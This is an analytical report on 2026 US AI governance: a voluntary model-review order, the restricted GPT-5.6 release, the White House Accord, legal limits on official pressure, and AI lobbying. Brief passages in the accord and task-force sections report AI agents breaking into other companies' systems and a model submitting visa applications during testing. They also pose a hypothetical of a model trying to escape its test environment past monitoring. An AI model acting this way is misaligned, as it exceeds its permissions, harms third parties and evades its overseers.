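The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't rely on this section to require a licence, but the order doesn't ban licensing. Another section preserves the powers agencies already have, and companies can't enforce any part of the order in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce used its export powers to require a licence for Fable and Mythos.

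### What changed between May and June

According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final figure of 30 was much closer to their request. An even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

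The companies got less of what they wanted on the other terms. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win" for the industry and said the rest of the order was practically the same. The government still decides which models to cover and helps choose who gets them first. Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to consult, where the May draft had named only the head of the standards institute that houses CAISI.

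### A finished framework that stayed secret

The administration said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The administration had still not published the framework on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Outsiders therefore have only the administration's word that the framework meets the terms of the order.

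Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that lawmakers had already criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. By September 3, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, amid criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. If it published the tests, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and hackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. These reasons don't explain why the procedure is secret too. A developer could know who makes the decision and how long it takes without learning anything about the tests.

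### Why CAISI stopped publishing

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the new order. They did not tell it to stop testing. The Wall Street Journal reported this, and Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

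Some officials suspected that Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, which had worked with CAISI's staff for years, lobbied to preserve its role. Companies had reason to fear that security officials would be quicker than CAISI to call a model dangerous and slow its release.

Implementing the order might explain a two-month pause in publishing, but in November, three months after the framework was supposedly finished, ABC News reported that CAISI was still not publishing. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

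CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, within days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now runs the centre as acting director. (The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

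### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 in June, before the framework existed. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stage the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Then the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

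A person familiar with the request said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI thought the model was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the code of major web browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks for an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

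About 20 companies got access on June 26. Two statements by Sam Altman make it fairly clear that officials could reject a customer. He wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to CNN's Hadas Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. He also wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI's public statement was more ambiguous. It said that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it merely sent officials a list.

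OpenAI agreed to the process but objected to it. It wrote that such a process should not become permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It accepted the limits because it considered them "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 9, OpenAI released the model to the public, 13 days after the limited launch. A source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official was right that the June order required no permission, but OpenAI still waited until the government had finished testing.

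### Could OpenAI have refused?

The request became public on June 25, less than two weeks after Commerce's letter had led Anthropic to switch off its newest models.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required an export licence | Asked for a limited release |
| When it acted | Three days after public release | Before release |
| Customers with access in the meantime | None | About 20 companies at first |
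| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

When OpenAI agreed to the limits, Fable was still offline and had no return date. OpenAI could see that launching against the government's wishes might lead to a similar shutdown, which would disrupt far more customers than a slow launch.

Altman also discussed GPT-5.6 on June 24 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios. No published account says that he or anyone else threatened OpenAI with export controls, but the letter to Anthropic made an explicit threat largely unnecessary.

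Some evidence suggests that OpenAI agreed freely. It had started working with officials on the release before they acted against Anthropic. It also criticised the process publicly on the day it complied, which a company that feared retaliation might not have done.

OpenAI probably agreed to the testing willingly and to the customer limits under pressure. Its models had been going through government tests since 2024, and Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea". But the company had not expected officials to approve each customer, and it accepted this as the quickest way to a full release. That is still a choice, though a company makes it differently when its rival's product has just disappeared from the market. (Courts have their own tests for when pressure of this kind becomes unlawful.)

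### The White House Accord

By September, officials' worry had shifted to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch, and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Each company promised four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

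- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the controls and receives reports from both.

The accord sets no penalties and does not require a common auditor or a single testing method. Suppose an auditor stages 100 attempts by a model to break out of its test environment, and the company's monitoring catches 80. The accord has no pass mark, so the company and its auditor would have to decide whether 80 was enough. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow published standards and answer to a regulator.

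A company that ignored the accord might still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, can treat a broken public promise to consumers as deception. But the accord's promises are so general that a violation would be hard to prove.

The companies seem to have been freer to refuse the accord than OpenAI was in June. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is unclear whether Trump asked them to. The accord also imposed little on signatories, because it did not delay any model or give officials a say over customers.

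The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop shared standards, which might eventually become law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### What the signatories have done since

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

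| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too soon to tell whether the companies would keep their promises.

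Trump said at the September meeting that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He named no members and had not announced the board by early December. Five days after the meeting, he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by four government officials.

The force adopted a charter in mid-October, Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its first "action" came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, she reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. When Trump announced the force, he did not give it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* The force's leaders have since negotiated the deadlines, but they have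 not said what they would do if a company missed one.

### What the government gains by asking

Officials can act faster by asking companies to cooperate than by waiting for legislation. They limited GPT-5.6 while their own framework was unfinished and Congress had passed no law on releasing models, and the limits ended within two weeks. The NSA can also change its threshold as models improve. A threshold written into a statute in 2026 might cover every ordinary model by 2028, and Congress would have to vote again to change it.

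But this flexibility makes it hard for a developer to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. It also expects that if most developers join a voluntary process, those that stay out may face informal pressure and reputational damage.

The choice of trusted partners affects other companies too. If a bank gets a powerful cybersecurity model a month before its competitors, it can fix its own software first. A security firm with the same head start can sell a service that its competitors can't yet match. With GPT-5.6, the first partners' head start lasted less than two weeks, but under the June order the partner stage could last much longer.

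Critics who disagree about how much to regulate AI have made similar complaints about officials' discretion. Juan Londoño of the free-market Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, told CNN that the Fable episode showed an "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach".

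There is no proof that officials have used the review process to reward or punish a company, and in June they restricted OpenAI's new model as well as Anthropic's. But they treated the two companies very differently, and because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check whether a Google or xAI model with similar abilities would get the same scrutiny.

Without revealing its tests, the administration could fix much of this by publishing who decides, how long a review and the partner stage may last, how it chooses partners, and how a developer can object. OpenAI similarly called in June for "a repeatable process for future model releases". Some members of Congress would make review mandatory. A developer might have more freedom under a mandatory review with published limits and a right of appeal than under a voluntary one it is afraid to refuse.

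## When does official pressure on a company break the law?

Officials may ask a company to do something, argue for it and criticise the company in public, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening to use government power to suppress speech. Courts don't treat every request like the one to limit GPT-5.6 as illegal, and OpenAI was formally free to refuse it. Because the rule protects speech, it helps a company most when officials want to change what someone says, and much less when they want to change a release date or replace a chief executive.

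### Persuasion and coercion

The Supreme Court set the limit in 1963, when it ruled against Rhode Island's "informal censorship" in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. The state had created a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission could not ban anything, so it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and told them that the police had the lists too. In early letters, it warned that the attorney general "will act for us in case of non-compliance", according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026). In later ones, it said that cooperation would remove the need to recommend prosecution. After a police officer made follow-up visits, one distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and their publishers sued.

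The Court ruled for the publishers. It held that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats, even though the commission had no power to punish anyone.

The Supreme Court unanimously applied the same rule in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members, some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to stop.

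Vullo could criticise the NRA as forcefully as she liked and enforce the insurance law, but she could not use her enforcement power to punish the group's advocacy. An offer to overlook violations could be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. The Court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it assumed the NRA's account was true. It left open whether Vullo was immune from paying damages, and the appeals court ruled in July 2025 that she was.

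Lower courts usually consider four things when they decide whether a message was coercive:

- its wording and tone
- the official's power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took it as a threat
- whether it mentioned bad consequences.

None of these settles the question alone. The Supreme Court gave the example of a strongly worded letter, which a local group would take more seriously from a federal prosecutor than from an out-of-state school board. By the same reasoning, a request from the Commerce Secretary, whose department licenses exports, puts more pressure on an AI developer than the same request from an official with no power over the company.

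### Why the *Murthy* plaintiffs lost

In the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Some of the administration's messages were fairly aggressive. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook, wrote that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it". The White House also publicly raised the possibility of changing the laws that protect platforms.

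The Court never decided whether this was coercion. It held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them a future injury that a court order would prevent.

The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts. Facebook announced stricter COVID-19 rules before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule. To show that government pressure caused a restriction, each plaintiff needed evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it.

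**Future harm.** The plaintiffs wanted an order against further pressure, which required a risk of future harm, but the most intense contacts had faded by the time they sued in 2022. A claim for damages would have depended on past injuries instead.

**Remedy.** Even if officials stopped calling, the platforms could keep enforcing the same policies.

The remaining plaintiffs later reached a settlement with the Trump administration. Sullum (2026) reported in *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media* that the settlement, if the judge approved it, would bar three health and cybersecurity bodies from threatening platforms over protected speech.

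Causation is easier to prove when officials claim credit for a company's decision. In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration enforcement, "and Apple did so". Apple removed a similar app, Eyes Up, around the same time, and Facebook took down a Chicago group that shared sightings of immigration agents. The maker of Eyes Up and the founder of the Facebook group sued, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026). Apple and Facebook, which had received the demands, were not plaintiffs. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reported in April that a court had ruled against Bondi.

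### Pressure that isn't about speech

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned in *Vullo* that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because governments enforce most laws by threatening penalties. A court also has to find that the coercion restricted someone's speech or punished them for it.

OpenAI might persuade a court that the GPT-5.6 request was coercive, since it came so soon after the export order against Anthropic. But officials were reportedly worried about the model's hacking abilities, not about opinions in its answers, so OpenAI would have to argue that limiting who can use a model limits speech, which is far from settled. It would have a much stronger case if officials had threatened to delay the model because it criticised the president.

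A company can also argue that officials had no legal authority for what they did. This argument works better against a written order than a telephone call. Federal law generally lets companies challenge an agency's final decisions, and a request that a company is formally free to refuse may not count as one.

### When the government is paying

The government has more freedom as a customer because it has to choose between suppliers and tell them what it wants. Two Supreme Court cases limit that freedom.

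In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county board ended a rubbish collector's contract after he repeatedly criticised the board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. Courts still weigh the government's interests as a customer, and the government wins if it shows that it would have ended the contract anyway. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers a company bidding for its first contract.

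*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) was about federal money for fighting HIV abroad. Congress had barred groups from using the money to promote prostitution and required most of them to adopt a policy opposing it. The Supreme Court held that the policy requirement was unconstitutional because the government can decide what speech it pays for but can't use that money to control what a group says outside the funded programme.

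Under these rules, the Pentagon can choose a developer because its model does what the Pentagon needs, but it can't drop one because its chief executive wrote a critical essay. The two courts in the Anthropic cases disagreed mainly about which of these had happened. An agency can require neutral answers from a chatbot it buys, but it probably can't require the developer to endorse the administration's views on diversity. A condition on how a developer trains its model is harder to classify, because it can affect more than the product the agency is buying.

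### The demand that Intel's chief executive resign

On August 7, 2025, Trump wrote on social media that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED" and must resign immediately. Senator Tom Cotton had just questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies and their possible links to China's military. Tan said there was misinformation about his past roles and that he had always met high legal and ethical standards. After meeting Tan at the White House on August 11, Trump praised him and dropped the demand. The Commerce Department proposed the share deal a week later.

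Trump linked the two events when he announced the deal, saying that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the United States $10 billion. That is good evidence that Trump saw the threat to Tan's job as useful in the negotiations, but it does not show that he planned the deal when he made the demand. Cotton's concerns gave him another reason for the demand, and no public record shows an official offering to leave Tan alone in return for shares.

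Even if a trade were proven, *Vullo* would be a poor fit, because Trump was not trying to suppress anything Intel or Tan had said. The shareholder suit over the Intel deal argues instead that Commerce had no authority to take the shares. Tan would also have struggled to win damages from Trump, because the Supreme Court held in 1982 that presidents can't be sued for damages over their official acts.

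### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026, Trump pushed in the opposite direction, to get Jensen Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive. The board had accepted Huang's resignation on November 11, after he admitted being unfaithful to his wife. One of the women was reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which the Chinese government denied. On November 17 the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*.

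Nvidia and Trump both say that the government was involved. Nvidia confirmed that senior officials had given its board input, and said this helped it conclude that Huang's return posed no security risk. Trump told CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important," according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A person familiar with the matter said that Vice President JD Vance had also urged the board that weekend to bring Huang back.

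Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into a board meeting. Trump said he was represented at the meeting but would not confirm that he had joined it himself. The board's chairman said only that Huang was the right person to lead the company and that his return was in the interests of shareholders, employees and customers.

Nobody has published evidence that an official threatened Nvidia, and Nvidia has not disclosed what the officials told the board. The directors had a good reason to ask the government whether Huang was a security risk, since it knew things they did not. They also had ordinary business reasons to want him back, and the shares rose by more than 31% on the day of the announcement. But the directors would have known, without anyone mentioning it, that Nvidia needed export licences from an administration whose president had publicly said whom he wanted in charge.

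Trump's intervention probably changed the outcome, given how quickly the board reversed itself. That makes it influence, but isn't enough to make it illegal. John Coffee, a corporate law scholar at Columbia, said the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House" (Boyle, Green and Trentmann, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump*). He was mostly criticizing the directors. A shareholder could accuse them of putting the president's wishes ahead of the company's interests, but would find it hard to show a loss because the share price rose so much.

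The government owned no part of Nvidia and had no formal say over its management. It did negotiate the right to name a board member at US Steel, according to The Standard's *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*. Democrats have promised to investigate the Nvidia episode when they take control of Congress in January, which may reveal what officials told Nvidia's board.

### Why companies rarely sue

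A company that wins in court still needs the government's permission for other things, as Nvidia does for its chip exports. Grossi (2026), in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, argues that every company with a federal contract or approval learns from cases like Anthropic's that taking a public stand can hurt it. Her argument doesn't depend on officials making further threats. Grossi is not neutral, because she filed a brief in the California case.

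Courts are also slow compared with AI releases. OpenAI's limited launch lasted 13 days. Anthropic got its first ruling in California 17 days after it sued, which was unusually fast, but waited more than five months for a final judgment. A developer that expects officials to relent within weeks will usually do better by cooperating.

People harmed by a company's decision to comply may be more willing to sue than the company is, but *Murthy* makes it hard for them to show that the government caused their injury. They often don't know that an official made a request. A customer sued over Commerce's June order, but Anthropic did not. As the Harvard Law Review essay pointed out, the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which gave Anthropic a possible defence.

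A company is less likely to win a legal challenge to government pressure when national security is involved. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on military risks, as the D.C. Circuit was in Anthropic's case, and the evidence may be classified.

Companies also benefit from good relations with the government. Huang's friendship with Trump helped him get his job back, and a company that sues is less likely to get similar help. A lack of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that officials are staying within the law.

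### Would publishing the contacts help?

In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court noted that voters are an especially poor check on threats made in private. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have proposed making such contacts public and easier to challenge. Their bill, the *JAWBONE Act* (2026), covers broadcasters, online platforms and AI providers. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version 18 to 10 in September.

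As introduced, the bill would let people sue federal agencies and officials who coerce a company, or try to, in order to change lawful expression, including an AI system's answers. A judge could allow 30 days of evidence-gathering before deciding whether to dismiss a case, which would help plaintiffs who suspect pressure but can't yet prove it. Plaintiffs would still need standing, a constitutional requirement that Congress can't remove.

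Agencies would also have to log their contacts with companies about expression, including telephone calls, and send the records to a central office at least every 120 days. The office would publish a summary of each contact and any request it contained. The log would exclude classified material, and officials could black out other sensitive details.

Senator Maria Cantwell objected that the bill could make ordinary safety work illegal. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The bill exempts enforcement of federal law, but no federal law sets standards for what a model may output. Cruz disagreed with her reading and promised to work with her on the AI provisions.

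Cantwell's example seems too broad, since the bill's original text bans coercion rather than requests and protects only lawful speech. But the text's definition of coercion includes implying that an "unfavorable action" is possible. If the company also wanted a lease from the Energy Department, the employee could not be sure how a judge would see the request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the bill but likewise warned that treating all official contact as coercion would discourage useful cooperation.

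Cantwell also tried to remove the public log, but the committee rejected her amendment by 15 votes to 13. A related bill from Senator Eric Schmitt would remove a platform's legal protection for users' posts if the platform based content decisions on officials' messages, with exceptions for law enforcement and national security. That would give companies a reason to resist pressure, but it would punish the company that gave in rather than the official who threatened it.

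Grossi also wants courts to shift the burden of proof to officials when a company depends on the government for something such as a licence and can show suspicious timing or revealing statements. The officials would then have to prove that they would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This would help companies that can't see the government's internal records. It would also mean more lawsuits over ordinary contract decisions, since many suppliers criticise the government and almost all depend on it for something.

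The log would have come too late to help OpenAI in June, because GPT-5.6 was on general release well before the first 120-day deadline. It would also leave out much of the pressure on AI companies. The bill would not require anyone to record Trump's demand at Intel or his campaign at Nvidia, because both concerned who ran a company rather than what it published.

Congress could widen the log to cover requests about release dates, customers, executives and shares. The main objection is that developers now tell CAISI about security flaws in confidence, and they might share less if a summary of what they said could become public. Officials could delay publishing those entries until the developer had fixed the flaw. That reason for secrecy would not apply to an official's call to a company about who should be chief executive.

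## How do AI companies try to shape government policy?

AI companies lobby officials, fund election campaigns, hire former officials and draft bills for Congress. Federal law requires them to disclose their lobbying, including some of what they ask of officials. The JAWBONE Act would also make officials record what they ask of companies.

### Lobbying

A company that employs lobbyists files a quarterly report listing its total lobbying costs, the subjects it raised and the agencies it contacted. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each set a company record for lobbying spending, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

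| Company | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $5.6 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $3.8 million |
| Nvidia | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | about $12 million or more | about $9 million or more |
| Microsoft | at least $8 million | at least $6 million |

The 2026 totals for Anthropic and OpenAI combine half-year figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) with third-quarter filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Google and Microsoft figures are estimates based on their usual quarterly spending. Meta spent more than any of them in 2025, about $26 million.

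The $6 million total for Nvidia's lobbying in 2026 looks too high. Nvidia spent about $1.4 million in the second quarter and first exceeded $2 million in a quarter in the third, so its own reports can't add up to that much. The total may also include separate reports from the outside firms Nvidia hires, which would count some of the money twice. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from OpenAI and Anthropic, so small differences between the companies' totals mean little.

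These are tiny sums for the companies. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying cost it about 16 minutes of sales.

Lobbying disclosure forms list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took, and they can't show whether the lobbying worked, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Anthropic, for example, listed export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and OpenAI listed antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The forms also exclude election spending. A chief executive who only occasionally meets officials doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so the forms would reveal very little about a conversation like the one in which Sam Altman offered Trump shares in AI companies.

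### Election money

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money directly to candidates. The two largest AI super PAC networks have different policy goals.

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, favours light federal regulation that overrides state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, although its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network has one committee for Democrats, one for Republicans and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

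Public First wants stricter AI rules. Its main group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

Meta set up its own political committees and concentrated on the states, whose legislatures have passed most American AI laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state politics, starting in Texas and Illinois.

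In the November midterms, at least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. The new members supported by Public First include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

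Those success rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 incumbents in safe seats would probably see nearly all of them win without having changed any result.

The contested races are more informative, but they don't point one way:

- **New York.** Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, in a Democratic primary for the House in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost.
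- **North Carolina.** A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee survive a primary challenge, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.
- **South Carolina.** Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

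A national swing to the Democrats probably explains Graham's defeat better than anything to do with AI. Both networks had also mostly withdrawn by then, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

Leading the Future might still influence legislators it never spends against. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, accuses Leading the Future of trying to scare legislators away from AI regulation, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A state senator who saw $8 million go into defeating Bores might drop a bill without telling anyone why, and a count of wins would not include that influence.

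The network also rewards allies. It backed Representative Jay Obernolte in his June 2 primary, calling candidates like him "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Two days after the primary, he released a draft bill to override state AI laws. He was already a leading House voice on AI, so he probably held this position before the group backed him.

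### People who move between companies and government

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, worked between Trump's two terms at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz, the firm run by two of Leading the Future's largest donors, to advise the White House on AI. Officials also leave government for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025, and so did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council.

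It is hard to say how much job moves between AI companies and government change policy. Few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and many of those who do have worked for a developer. But an official who hopes to work for one of these companies has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A company background can also count against someone, as it reportedly did when the White House removed Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, from CAISI.

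David Sacks has faced the most criticism over his financial interests. He stayed at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, while advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments unless they get a waiver, and the White House gave Sacks two in 2025, one for each subject. That November, The New York Times reported that he had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI.

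Sacks's spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false. She said he had followed the rules, that ethics officials had decided which kinds of AI investments he should sell, and that government service had cost him money. Sacks said he had refuted the newspaper's accusations in detail before it published them.

The waivers made it legal for Sacks to advise on AI, but he could still profit from the policies he recommended. He generally opposes heavy regulation, so he might well have given the same advice without the investments.

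### Preemption: from a ten-year ban to a federal minimum

AI companies have lobbied longest for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A developer that sells nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state AI rules in return for working with the federal government.

In spring 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The Senate strictly limits what such a bill can contain, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. A state could keep regulating AI if it gave up the money. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

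In December 2025, Trump tried again without Congress, ordering several agencies, including the Justice Department and the FTC, to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funds for states with such laws, and other agencies to consider withholding grants. Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone.

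Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "an executive order can't block states". The order did not repeal any state law, but a state that kept one risked being sued or losing funding. When Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, its summary still listed frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that the bill would affect.

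Obernolte and Trahan first released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The overridden laws would have included some that had little to do with catastrophic risk, such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful overall.

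The FRONTIER Act was narrower, barring states from adding requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, two weeks after the midterms, Trahan published a revised summary of the act, under which states could keep stronger laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Supporters of preemption have failed to get it through Congress, and their position has weakened since the spring of 2025. They still have some chance before January, while Republicans control both chambers. In September, Senate negotiators discussed blocking some state laws, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Semafor reported that AI companies were commenting on the Senate's draft before the public could read it.

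### The bill Anthropic circulated

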